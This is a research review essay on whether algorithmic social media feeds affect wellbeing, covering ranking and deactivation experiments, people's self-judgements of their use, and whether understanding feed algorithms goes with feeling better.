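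Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people liked, reposted or used X. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

A much larger and longer experiment tested whether better rankings improve wellbeing. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers held a competition for ranking algorithms that might benefit society. They then randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to one of five alternative rankings or the platforms' usual ones for six months, during and after the 2024 US election campaign. The project's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports a small drop in hostility between supporters of the two parties (0.03 standard deviations) and no effect on wellbeing.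 Participants with the new rankings reported more negative experiences on social media.

The new rankings changed the time people spent on each platform by less than half a minute a day, with slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. People who spend about as long as before in feeds made up largely of the same posts may not feel much different after six months. The researchers also chose the rankings mainly for their possible social benefits, and a ranking designed to improve mood might do better.

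### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks (*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, University of Warwick working paper, July 2026). They followed 664 people, some during the 2024 US election campaign and some outside it. One comparison group kept its normal feed, and another had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

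Hiding toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations on standard questionnaires. That is about 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and symptoms were still higher 12 weeks after the start. Hiding random posts had no effect, so the harm doesn't seem to come from gaps in the feed.

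Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from others. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, a larger change than in any other possible cause they measured. A rude post by a friend still shows what the friend cares about and is arguing over. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from big accounts. It was 0.17 among heavy Facebook users and 0.21 among heavy X users, but close to zero among heavy Reddit users, who mostly read about topics rather than people they know. Participants also thought less well of themselves compared with others, perhaps because they saw less bad behaviour to compare themselves with.

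The effect may depend heavily on the threshold for hiding posts. The extension hid any post with a toxicity score above 0.33, and the score estimates the share of people who would call the post toxic. It therefore hid posts that up to two thirds of people would not call toxic, probably including a lot of swearing, teasing and blunt political talk. Hiding only clear abuse might have had a different effect. The extension also worked only on computers, and covering phones might have changed the effect too.

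The Warwick result is hard to reconcile with the six-month experiment, which had 14 times as many participants and found no effect on wellbeing, although its rankings did not simply remove toxic posts. It fits better with the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. Hostile posts could make people angry as they read but also help them feel part of something, so removing the posts could improve people's mood in the moment and make them lonelier. Piccardi and colleagues didn't measure loneliness, and the Warwick researchers looked at symptoms over weeks, not reactions to single posts.

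Some separate evidence suggests that upsetting content can go together with feeling less alone. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026) examined what people wrote after they first saw a news feed. Their posts expressed more depression, anxiety and stress, most sharply at the start, but 41 percent less loneliness. However, the wording of posts is an indirect measure of feelings, and people who follow the news may write about grim subjects without being depressed.

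For now, the Warwick finding is a good reason not to assume that a more pleasant feed makes people feel better. Showing that removing rude posts generally harms people would require another trial of similar design.

### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

If feeds do a lot of harm, people who stop using them should feel much better. The largest test of this, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), ran before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the trial measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

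Before and after the study, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes tested.

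An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms, the change is as if 4 percent of people had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. Leaving Instagram had a larger effect among women aged 18 to 24, improving the index by 0.111, while the effect of leaving Facebook was concentrated among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these group comparisons in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the main result. The averages can also combine large benefits for some people with harm to others.

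This trial measured much more than the effect of ranking. Along with the ranked feed, participants gave up their friends' news, groups, adverts and the likes on their own posts, although they could still use Messenger and WhatsApp. Tracking data showed that people who left Facebook moved about three quarters of the time they saved to other apps. People who left Instagram spent as much time on their phones as before, partly on TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, so the Instagram part of the trial in particular compared one set of ranked feeds with another.

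Less than 1 percent of the people the researchers invited took part, and those who did were willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. Facebook may matter more to people who would have refused that offer.

### What short trials cannot settle

Some researchers use results like these to argue against the idea that social media is a main cause of the decline in American teenagers' mental health since about 2012. If it were, they say, quitting should help much more than it does. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that the trials can't test that idea because it differs in three ways from what they do test.

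In the trials, researchers ask current users to quit, but the idea concerns teenagers who start using social media. Felton imagines a girl who has used it heavily for two years and got into the habit of comparing herself with others. Three weeks away may do little to break the habit, but three weeks of first use might be enough to start it in someone else. The trials also last only weeks, while teenagers use social media for years.

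Felton's main objection is that in a trial, one person quits social media while nearly all their friends stay. Those friends may still show them posts, pass on their own distress, or make plans in a group chat that the person no longer sees. If mass use of social media has harmed teenagers by changing how they spend time together, it has harmed those who quit as well as those who stay, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure that harm.

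There is some evidence that leaving a ranked feed doesn't always undo the effects of joining one. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, who assigned X users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one engaged more and became more conservative in some of their opinions. Switching from the ranked feed to the time-ordered one had no comparable effect. These results concern politics rather than wellbeing.

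Felton's argument explains why small effects in trials are compatible with large harms, but those effects are just as compatible with small harms. Felton accepts that longer breaks might help more, and that the benefit might instead wear off as people get used to being away. Felton also doesn't claim to have shown that social media caused the decline, and notes that economic conditions may have contributed.

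Facebook's early years, when it opened to one group of colleges after another, provide a better test of mass adoption. Allcott and colleagues cite Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), who found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, an effect about 40 percent larger than that of leaving Facebook in 2020. Because whole campuses joined at once, the study avoids two of Felton's objections, and the effect was still modest. But Facebook had no news feed in 2004, and college students are older than the teenagers Felton has in mind, so the study doesn't show what happens when 13-year-olds grow up with ranked video.

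Felton suggests trials that assign whole groups, such as schools, to use less social media together. Trials of individuals are still useful to someone deciding whether to quit alone, because that person's friends, like the participants' friends, will stay on social media. The best estimate for someone quitting alone is a small average improvement in wellbeing.

Experiments on feeds can miss the effects of changing the ranking for everyone. In their guide to reranking with browser extensions, Piccardi and colleagues note that the method can't change the feeds of whole groups together and mostly works with posts the platform has already selected. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking also affects what people write, because they learn which posts get attention. If a platform stopped rewarding angry posts for everyone, people might write fewer of them, and an experiment that changes a few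 thousand feeds would miss that effect.

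## How well people judge the effect of social media on themselves

The average effect found in a trial is of limited use to one person deciding whether to spend less time on Instagram. They have to rely on their own sense of how it affects them, which may be wrong. To check this, researchers compare what people expect or believe about its effects with how they feel at the time. They often record feelings by experience sampling, in which an app asks people several times a day how they feel and what they have just been doing.

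### Expecting more from a session than it gives

Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy. A forecast has absolute accuracy if the feeling is as strong as the person predicted, and relative accuracy if the feeling differs from the person's usual level in the direction they predicted.

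Suppose a person expects half an hour on Instagram to leave them at 70 on a 100-point happiness scale, but they end up at 60. If their usual level is 50, they overestimated the effect but were right that Instagram would make them happier. If it is 65, they were wrong, because Instagram left them less happy than usual.

People can misjudge how Facebook affects their mood. *Facebook's emotional consequences* (2014), which reports three studies by the University of Innsbruck psychologists Christina Sagioglou and Tobias Greitemeyer, found that the longer people had been on Facebook, the worse their mood was afterwards. An experiment indicated that Facebook was the cause, but people had expected it to make them feel better, according to Pacific Standard's *Enjoy Life More*. General web browsing didn't seem to lower mood in the same way, and the drop was probably due to a feeling of having wasted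 time.

In two studies of Instagram, reported in *Affective Forecasting Errors in the Context of Social Networking Site Use*, Baum and Baumann (2021) compared how participants expected to feel with how they felt. Participants expected both more pleasure and more bad feeling than they experienced. Those who expected more pleasure spent longer on Instagram, but expectations of bad feeling were not linked to time spent.

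Baum and Baumann conclude that users spend too much time on Instagram because they overrate it. This is plausible, but people who enjoy Instagram would also expect more pleasure from it and use it more, so the link between expected pleasure and use doesn't show that better forecasts would reduce anyone's use. The 2014 participants made a more serious mistake because they were wrong about the direction of the effect. The Instagram users may only have expected every feeling to be stronger than it was, which is common in forecasts of all kinds.

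Moeck and colleagues measured such errors in daily life. Each evening for a week, 209 adults in Australia forecast how they would feel the next day, and they answered up to nine short surveys during the day. Their forecasts of pleasant feelings were about three points out of 100 too high. They predicted the direction of changes correctly but exaggerated the size. When people forecast a day 10 points more pleasant than usual for them, it turned out about 2.6 points more pleasant. A reanalysis of 11 older studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, came to a similar conclusion.

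People who open an app 20 times a day may not get better at predicting how it will make them feel. Experience often fails to correct such expectations, according to *The hedonic expectancy gap*, a paper on why people don't form healthy intentions. One reason is that people misremember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

The averages in the Australian study suggest another reason. In the evening, participants forecast unpleasant feelings of 29.5 out of 100 for the next day. During the day they reported 23.7. That night, when they rated the day as a whole, the average was 29.5 again. Anyone who checked the forecast against their memory would have thought it correct. (The memory needn't be a mistake, since people may reasonably judge a day by its worst hours.)

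People who correctly predict how content will affect them benefit only if they act on that prediction. Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, registered an experiment to test whether they do, with at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26. Participants say how much they would pay to keep certain kinds of video, such as weight-loss videos, out of a feed. They then watch TikTok videos for ten minutes and can skip any of them. The researchers measure whether participants skip what they wanted to avoid, and how the videos affect their mood and body image. This matters because the project's earlier field experiment found that platforms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity. Solheim and Wang planned to finish by the end of June 2026 and have not posted results in the registry.

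### Misjudging how much one uses it

People can notice that they feel worse on days of heavy social media use only if they know which days those were. In *Objective, Subjective, and Accurate Reporting of Social Media Use*, Johannes, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 96 students at an American university in spring 2019. Each evening for five days, the students estimated how long they had spent on social media. Compared with their iPhones' logs, they tended to overestimate.

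The paper also summarises a meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues, which found that people overestimated their use of technology by a factor of 1.21 on average, equivalent to estimating two hours of use as about two hours and 25 minutes. The difference from perfect accuracy was not statistically significant. Estimated and logged use correlated only moderately.

Overestimating by a constant proportion would do little harm, because someone who always overestimates their use by a fifth can still tell that they used social media more on Saturday than on Friday. The moderate correlation between estimated and actual use is a bigger problem, because it means that many people who think they use social media more than others do not, and many heavy users don't know they are.

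Errors could also depend on mood. If a dull, unhappy evening feels longer, a person may overestimate their scrolling and then blame it for their mood. Johannes and colleagues found no sign of this. Neither the students' personalities nor their feelings on the day predicted the size of the error, and less accurate students were no more or less happy. With 96 students, though, the study could have missed a weak link. Two earlier studies had found that people whose estimates were further from the log were more depressed but also more satisfied with life, which are hard results to explain together.

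### Regret after a session

Regret is a judgement that people often make unprompted. They compare what they did with what they could have done instead, so they can enjoy a session and still regret it. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, regret is close to the reflective self's judgement of what the impulsive self has been doing.

In *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), 21 people, mostly undergraduates, wore a smartwatch for a week while an app logged their phone use. They answered 1,445 short surveys after social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they thought they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers included both measures, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. On this evidence, people regret a planned hour less than a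 five-minute check that turned into half an hour.

This result is less informative than it looks. Saying "I stayed longer than I meant to" is already close to expressing regret, and people who regret a session may later remember a stricter plan than they had.

However, earlier studies that Ahmed and colleagues review found similar results with other measures. In a study of 86,402 sessions of app use, a session's length did not predict how meaningful or problematic it felt, but whether people opened the app out of habit or for a purpose did. In another study, users rarely regretted messaging or posting but often regretted scrolling through feeds and recommendations. In an analysis of more than 34,000 screenshots, people strayed from their original purpose in about 60 percent of sessions, and regret was highest when recommendations had drawn them away from it.

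Regret was also higher at night and after people had been using productivity apps. In interviews, participants described scrolling to put off a task and losing track of time. Users could learn to recognize patterns like these. Given two sessions, software using only phone activity from before each one could pick the session with more regret about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the smartwatch data raised this to 74 percent. By the researchers' own standard, though, the predictions were good enough to use for only five of 19 people, so the signs of a bad session may differ from person to person.

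### How much the effect differs from person to person

Early experience sampling studies looked for an effect that applied to everyone. In *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*, researchers texted people over 14 days in the early 2010s. The more people used Facebook between two texts, the worse they felt at the second, after accounting for how they had felt at the first. Feeling bad did not predict more Facebook use.

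An average like this can hide opposite effects, so *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effect separately for each person. For a week, 63 Dutch teenagers aged 14 and 15 reported six times a day how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. On average, they were no happier or unhappier after passive use (reading and watching without posting or replying), but 46 percent felt better after it, 44 percent felt much the same and 10 percent felt worse.

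These shares are rough, and the 10 percent is only six teenagers. Each participant answered about 34 surveys, and a simple correlation from 34 answers can easily be 0.3 too high or too low by chance, yet Beyens and colleagues counted any correlation beyond 0.10 as an effect. Their statistical model gives good evidence that teenagers differed in how they reacted to passive use, but it isn't reliable enough to place any one teenager in a group. Much of the passive use was reading WhatsApp messages, so the many teenagers who felt better may have been enjoying contact with friends rather than a ranked feed.

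van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, followed 479 Dutch teenagers for 100 days in the first half of 2023, when TikTok had become one of their main platforms. Each evening, participants rated how happy they had felt that day from 0 to 100, and used their phone's screen-time figures to report the minutes they had spent on their three main platforms.

| Study | Felt better | Little or no difference | Felt worse |
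|---|---|---|---|
| Beyens and colleagues, one week, passive use | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Later three-week study by the same group | 26% | nearly half | 28% |
| van der Wal and colleagues, 100 days | 11% | 24% | 64% |

The last row looks alarming partly because it counts small effects. Van der Wal and colleagues, who call their findings worrying, counted any standardized effect beyond 0.05, half the threshold used in 2020. The average effect was −0.08, so a teenager with an average effect would count as harmed. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, that teenager would be about 1.2 points less happy out of 100 on a day with about an hour and a half more social media than usual. Their happiness would ordinarily vary by about 15 points from one day to the next.

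Nobody could notice a one-point difference against swings of that size. A teenager who said social media made no difference to their mood would be wrong by the study's definition, but would still be describing their experience fairly.

It is also unclear how much of the effect social media caused. A teenager who is ill in bed or has quarrelled with a friend may scroll more because they are having a bad day. The researchers adjusted for how happy people had been the day before, but that can't account for events on the day itself.

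More time on TikTok (−0.09), YouTube (−0.08) and Instagram (−0.05) went with less happiness, while time on WhatsApp made no difference and more time on Snapchat went with slightly more happiness (+0.03). TikTok, YouTube and Instagram are built largely around recommended content, whereas WhatsApp and Snapchat are mainly for messaging people one knows. For someone who uses both kinds of app, no single answer about how social media affects them would be correct.

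### Whether a person's effect lasts

If only some people react badly to social media, it would help people to know whether they do, assuming their reactions stay the same over time. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Changing or stable?* with two three-week experience sampling studies of the same 297 students at a Dutch secondary school, in November 2019 and June 2020. They estimated the effect of Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp on each student's happiness both times.

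The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.11, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.25 for effects on self-esteem and 0.05 for effects on how close students felt to their friends. The students' happiness and social media use were more stable between the two studies, with correlations of 0.73 for average happiness and 0.51 for time spent on social media.

Between the two studies, about half of the students (51 percent) switched between a positive, a negative and no effect on happiness. Another 40 percent showed little or no effect both times. Only 6 percent showed a positive effect in both studies, and 3 percent, about nine students, showed a negative effect in both.

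Chance alone would make stable effects look unstable here, because each estimate contains a lot of noise. The standard correction is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{k_1 k_2}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the shares of the variation in each set of estimates that reflect real differences between people. If both shares were a half, even perfectly stable effects would show a correlation of only 0.5, and the observed 0.11 would correspond to a true one of 0.22. Knowing a student's effect in November would then still account for only about 5 percent of the differences in June.

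A Covid lockdown also closed schools between the two studies, from March to May 2020. Social media use was associated with feeling closer to friends after the lockdown but not before it. In the second study, the researchers asked about time spent slightly differently, and students answered 58 percent of the surveys, down from 77 percent in the first. Stability could be higher over an ordinary half-year.

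Still, this is a problem for the idea that people should learn how social media affects them. A student who correctly concluded in November that it was bad for them could have been wrong by June because the effect had changed. For many other students, social media had no effect worth knowing about.

Pouwels and colleagues suggest that effects may depend on temporary circumstances. For example, they say social media may be good for people during a romance and bad for them after a break-up. If so, people's more specific judgments about themselves, such as "Scrolling at night when I should be working annoys me", might stay true for longer than general ones like "Instagram is bad for me". Neither this study nor the one on regret followed people for long enough to test that.

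### Bad for others, fine for me

Teenagers' answers about the effects of social media depend heavily on whom the question is about. *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (Faverio, Anderson and Park, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 1,391 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2024. The share who saw a neutral effect on their peers comes from HispanicAd's *10 facts about teens and social media*, which reprints Pew's text.

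| Effect of social media | On people their age | On themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly negative | 48% (32% in 2022) | 14% (9% in 2022) |
| Neither | 41% | 58% |
| Mostly positive | 11% (24% in 2022) | 28% |

According to Nesi, a psychologist on the survey's advisory board, in *New data*, teenagers say social media is bad, "just not for them".

These answers are hard to reconcile. If teenagers are right about themselves, twice as many benefit as suffer, and nearly half are too pessimistic about their peers. If they are right about their peers, many who report no harm to themselves are overlooking it. Both answers could also be right, if teenagers call the effect on their peers negative because a minority suffers badly. A girl whose friend developed an eating disorder might reasonably call the effect on her age group negative and the effect on herself neutral.

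There is some evidence that teenagers overlook harm to themselves. In the same survey, 45 percent said social media hurt the amount of sleep they got, 40 percent their productivity and 19 percent their mental health. So at least 31 percent said it hurt their sleep but did not call its overall effect on them negative.

Teenagers who answered "neither positive nor negative" seem to be weighing the good against the bad rather than failing to notice the harm, and they may mean that the two roughly balance. Three quarters of the teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 30 percent said it helped their friendships, compared with 7 percent who said it hurt them. The Dutch diary study found more harm than teenagers report, but most of it was too small for them to feel.

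The evidence that teenagers are misled about others is somewhat stronger. Between 2022 and 2024, the share who saw a negative effect on their peers rose by 16 points, while the share who saw one on themselves rose by five. Yet the shares who said social media made them feel overwhelmed by drama, left out, under pressure to post or worse about their own lives hardly changed. A 16-point rise would be surprising if teenagers were judging by what their peers were going through. Public warnings are a more likely source, as the US Surgeon General, among others, had called social media a threat to teenagers. Some experiences did get worse, such as feeling that social media gave them people to support them through tough times, which fell from 67 to 52 percent.

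A later survey found that teenagers were still fairly unconcerned about how social media affected them. In April 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) published its first detailed comparison of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat among teenagers. PetaPixel's *Teenagers in the US Say Social Media Isn’t Particularly Harming Them* (2026) reports that about one in ten of the 1,458 respondents thought the platforms harmed their wellbeing, but 37 percent of TikTok users said the app disturbed their sleep and 29 percent said it affected their productivity.

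The best test would ask teenagers how social media affects them and compare each answer with that teenager's own diary. Pew did not collect diaries, and the Dutch studies were designed to answer other questions. Without that comparison, the most reasonable reading is that teenagers are roughly right that social media has little overall effect on their mood, less attentive to particular harms such as lost sleep, and too ready to assume that everyone else is affected worse.

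### When the belief itself affects the feeling

People's beliefs about social media may also change how they feel after using it. Someone convinced that scrolling is bad for them might feel guilty after a pleasant half-hour of it, and someone who blames social media for a low mood might miss another cause. Such beliefs are common and vary a lot between groups. Among parents and teenagers at least somewhat concerned about teenagers' mental health, 44 percent of parents and 22 percent of teenagers told Pew that social media harmed it most.

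Two of the studies above fit this idea. The drop in mood among Facebook users in 2014 seemed to come from a sense of wasted time, which depends on how people think they should spend their time. In the 100-day study, participants looked up their screen time for the same questionnaire in which they rated their day. If they saw the number first, a high one could have lowered their rating, and part of the measured effect of using social media would then have come from disapproving of it. Neither study tried to separate the effect of use from the effect of disapproval.

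Researchers can fairly easily change what people believe about social media's effect on them. In *Tweet Moodifier* (2019), 28 Twitter users tried a tool meant to make them more aware of the emotions in what they read and posted. Beforehand, they were unsure what emotional content they were reading or posting. Afterwards, they agreed significantly more strongly that Twitter and the people they were connected to there influenced how they felt. The researchers took this as a gain in awareness. It may have been, but a tool that keeps pointing out emotions also suggests that they matter, so people would report more influence after using it even if they had become no better at judging themselves. Showing a real gain would require checking their answers against their moods.

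## Whether understanding the algorithm goes with better wellbeing

People judge the effects of social media on themselves only roughly, so understanding the system that picks their posts might help them. Campaigners for better teaching tend to assume it does. The University of Bristol policy briefing *Algorithmic literacy must improve to support young people’s wellbeing* calls anxiety about algorithms a global public health issue and recommends interactive, game-like ways of learning about them.

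Researchers have rarely tested whether people who understand their feeds feel better. Most of the relevant studies ask people once how much they know about algorithms and how they feel, so any link between the two could have several causes.

### How the two could be connected

Someone who learns that lingering on a video brings more like it may start to scroll quickly past upsetting videos, get a more pleasant feed and feel better. Someone else may conclude from the same fact that the platform is always watching and that resisting it is pointless. A person who can't stop watching videos about dieting could use the knowledge to find more of them. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self could use such knowledge just as effectively as the reflective self.

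Understanding the algorithm may also make no difference, because mood depends mostly on other things. Or feeling bad may come first and lead people to pay more attention to their feed, or to blame it.

| What happens | What a one-time survey would find |
|---|---|
| Knowledge gives people control, and they use it to improve their feed | People who know more feel better |
| Knowledge helps people find more of what they can't stop watching | People who know more feel worse |
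| Knowledge makes people suspicious or resigned | People who know more feel worse |
| Knowledge changes nothing that affects mood | No link |
| Feeling bad makes people notice or blame the algorithm | People who notice it more feel worse |

If a survey finds that people who know about the algorithm feel worse, we still can't tell whether teaching people about algorithms would harm them. Surveying the same people several times is more informative, because it shows whether their understanding changes before or after their mood does.

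### Loneliness and an algorithm that seems not to care

Samuel Hardman Taylor of the University of Illinois Chicago and Mina Choi asked the same people several times about how they see the algorithm, rather than what they know about it. *Study explores link between social media algorithms and loneliness* (Dolan, 2024) describes their two studies of Instagram. Taylor and Choi asked users how responsive the algorithm seemed (how much it understood them and supported their goals) and how insensitive it seemed (how much it ignored or undermined them).

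In the first study, 468 people aged 19 to 68 answered one survey. At every age, people who saw the algorithm as more insensitive were lonelier. Seeing it as responsive went with less loneliness among younger adults but more among older adults, possibly because the older adults were using Instagram in place of meeting people.

In the second study, 155 students answered three surveys over four weeks. Students who were lonelier in one survey tended to find the algorithm less responsive in a later one, but how responsive they found it did not predict their later loneliness. This suggests that loneliness affects how people see the algorithm, rather than the other way round.

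The evidence against the other direction is weaker. Loneliness may not change much in four weeks, which would leave little change to predict, and 155 students are too few to detect a small effect. Dolan also describes this result for responsiveness, but in the first study insensitivity was the perception associated with loneliness at every age.

Taylor told Dolan that loneliness "may beget more loneliness" because of how lonely people perceive algorithms. For that to happen, seeing the algorithm as unsupportive would have to make people lonelier later, and the study did not find that it did. Taylor and Choi have some indirect support for this effect. Users who saw the algorithm as supportive were more likely to comment on, like and browse posts from people they knew, and users who did so were less lonely. But people who feel close to their friends would probably comment on their friends'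 posts more anyway.

Lonely people might find the algorithm less responsive for at least two reasons. They may judge it too harshly. According to *Loneliness skews partner perceptions, harming relationships and reinforcing isolation* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), lonely people underestimate how much their loved ones care about them, and they could misread a feed in a similar way. Or they may be right, since Instagram can't show many posts from friends to someone whose few friends rarely post. Distinguishing these explanations would require examining the feeds themselves as well as people's opinions of them.

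### Liking the algorithm is not the same as understanding it

Someone can feel that TikTok "gets" them without knowing that it records how long they watch, and an engineer who knows every signal may find the resulting feed tiresome. *Data fairness*, a study of how users judge platforms' handling of their data, separates awareness of algorithms from algorithmic attitude, which is how useful, trustworthy and acceptable people find them. Perceived responsiveness, the feeling that an app "gets" you, is much closer to an attitude than to awareness.

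The most encouraging results concern how responsive users find the algorithm. Taylor and Y. Anthony Chen's *The lonely algorithm problem* (2024) reports a survey of TikTok users and a two-week diary study. People whose "For You" page often showed them positive content relevant to their identity found the algorithm more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt more socially connected. Seeing the algorithm as insensitive did not predict how connected people felt, whereas on Instagram it was linked with loneliness.

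In a survey of 500 people in the United States, Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025, *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*) similarly found that those who saw TikTok's algorithm as more responsive reported better emotional wellbeing. A well-matched feed may make people feel better, or people in a good mood may rate most things more favorably, including their feed.

Masciantonio and Gugushvili also ran a two-week experiment with 612 people in the EU, where TikTok users can turn personalization off. Turning it off made the algorithm seem less responsive but had no measurable effect on mental health. If seeing the algorithm as responsive were an important cause of wellbeing, mental health should have dropped somewhat.

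Two weeks is short, though, and the change reduced problematic use of TikTok as well as altering people's opinion of the algorithm. That reduction could have made up for any loss. In *For you vs. for everyone*, a study of 88 TikTok users, people likewise spent less time on a less personalized feed and regulated their use better, but enjoyed the feed less.

Awareness of algorithms is related to attitudes towards them, but not in a fixed direction. Ren and Jiang (2026), in *The impact of social media usage on algorithmic literacy among Chinese adults*, surveyed 951 people aged 18 to 45. Those who were more aware of algorithms had more positive and less ambivalent attitudes to them. However, people's attitudes depended more on whether they felt in control of events and how much they cared about accuracy than on their awareness. In the Norwegian surveys by Gran and colleagues, more aware people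 had firmer views, both positive and negative. Whether aware people like or dislike algorithms is therefore little evidence of whether awareness is good for them.

### Knowing more and doing less

The main evidence that knowledge leads to resignation comes from Chung's survey of young Americans. Participants rated their own awareness and knowledge of algorithms from 1 to 5, and Chung compared these ratings with their opinions of social media content and what they said they would do about it. A correlation of −1 would mean that people who know more always score lower, and 0 would mean no link.

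| Measure | Correlation with awareness and knowledge |
|---|---|
| Confidence that content is accurate and balanced | −0.40 |
| Belief that the feed shows diverse views | −0.20 |
| Intention to act against misinformation | −0.23 |
| Intention to seek out other perspectives | −0.08 (not significant) |

People who knew more about the algorithm trusted their feeds less, but they were also less inclined to correct misinformation. The second link is modest, with a correlation of −0.23 that accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's intentions.

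*When knowing more means doing less* also reports that people who knew more were less willing to seek out other perspectives, but this appears only in a multi-step statistical model. In that model, people who know more think their feed shows fewer viewpoints, and people who think so are less inclined to look for others. Neither the simple correlation nor an ordinary regression showed any link between knowledge and seeking other perspectives. Chung prefers the model because it accounts for measurement error, but accepts that it shows only associations.

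Chung calls the possible explanation *algorithmic cynicism*. It builds on privacy research, which suggests that people who think they have no say over their data may stop trying to protect it. Similarly, users who learn how much a platform decides may come to think that nothing they do matters. Chung acknowledges that this is tentative, since the survey took place only once, the analysis was exploratory and not registered in advance, and the study did not measure cynicism.

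Some of the inaction may be sensible, because a comment that corrects a false post can help spread it. It can also bring the commenter more posts like it, as some participants in the workshops by Milton and colleagues feared. People who understand the ranking best have the most reason to hesitate. But this can't fully explain the inaction, because Chung's questions about acting against misinformation also covered reporting it to the platform.

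The survey also can't show whether knowledge makes people unhappy, because it didn't measure wellbeing. Chung describes low confidence in what one reads as greater concern, but a person can calmly consider a feed unreliable. People who stay out of arguments with strangers may well be happier.

Resignation is easier to see in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, which reports interviews with young people who had experience of eating disorders. They knew TikTok would respond to even a single sign of interest in videos about eating disorders. Some had watched such videos by accident and others out of "morbid curiosity", but all felt powerless to some degree. Those who had gone looking for the videos couldn't get their feed to move on to other topics.

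Their understanding of the mechanism seems broadly right, given how quickly test accounts on TikTok fill up with a topic. But they lacked a reliable way to use this knowledge. We can't tell whether it made them feel worse without comparing them with people who had the same feeds and didn't know why.

### Feeling in control of a random feed

A laboratory experiment seems to show the opposite of resignation. In *Resistance or compliance?*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 75 students at a Chinese university to be told either that an algorithm had chosen the posts they would see based on their habits, or that the posts were random. Both groups actually saw random posts.

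Each student then read 30 short posts with pictures. Fifteen were about daily life, and an experimenter invited the student to browse them while waiting for a teacher. The other 15 were about films and television, and the student had to find a film to show at a class meeting. Afterwards, students rated their agreement from 1 to 7 with five statements, such as "I want to see more materials". Yuan and colleagues call the average "compliance", although it mostly measures how much students liked the posts and wanted more.

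The group that believed in the algorithm scored higher on both tasks, with 5.83 against 4.75 when looking for a film and 5.44 against 4.91 when waiting. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect, because it reports an overall average of 5.36 for that group, which is lower than both scores it should combine. The group scored higher with either set of figures.

Yuan and colleagues argue that awareness gave students a sense of power, which made them feel in control of the information and therefore more willing to accept it. The evidence for these steps is weaker. The group that believed in the algorithm reported more power, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the questions were about power in general, such as whether one can get others to listen. The chain from power to control to liking appeared only in the film task. Students answered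 all these questions after browsing, so enjoying the posts may have made them feel more in control.

A more basic problem is that no algorithm had selected the posts, so the students labelled "aware" held a false belief, and those who thought the posts were random were right. Yuan and colleagues also excluded seven students whose answers about how the posts had been chosen didn't match what they had been told, so the results come from people who remembered and largely accepted that explanation.

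The experiment is better evidence about feeling in control than about understanding. Students could only press a key to see the next post, and the key worked the same way for everyone, so any sense of control came from what they had heard. Placebo controls that made people more satisfied with their news feeds seem to have worked similarly.

Users can also make the opposite mistake, when a feed improves too slowly for them to notice. On real platforms, people seem to make both mistakes. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports that users have less control over the "For You" page than they think, but also that some complain of seeing the same kinds of videos after pressing "not interested".

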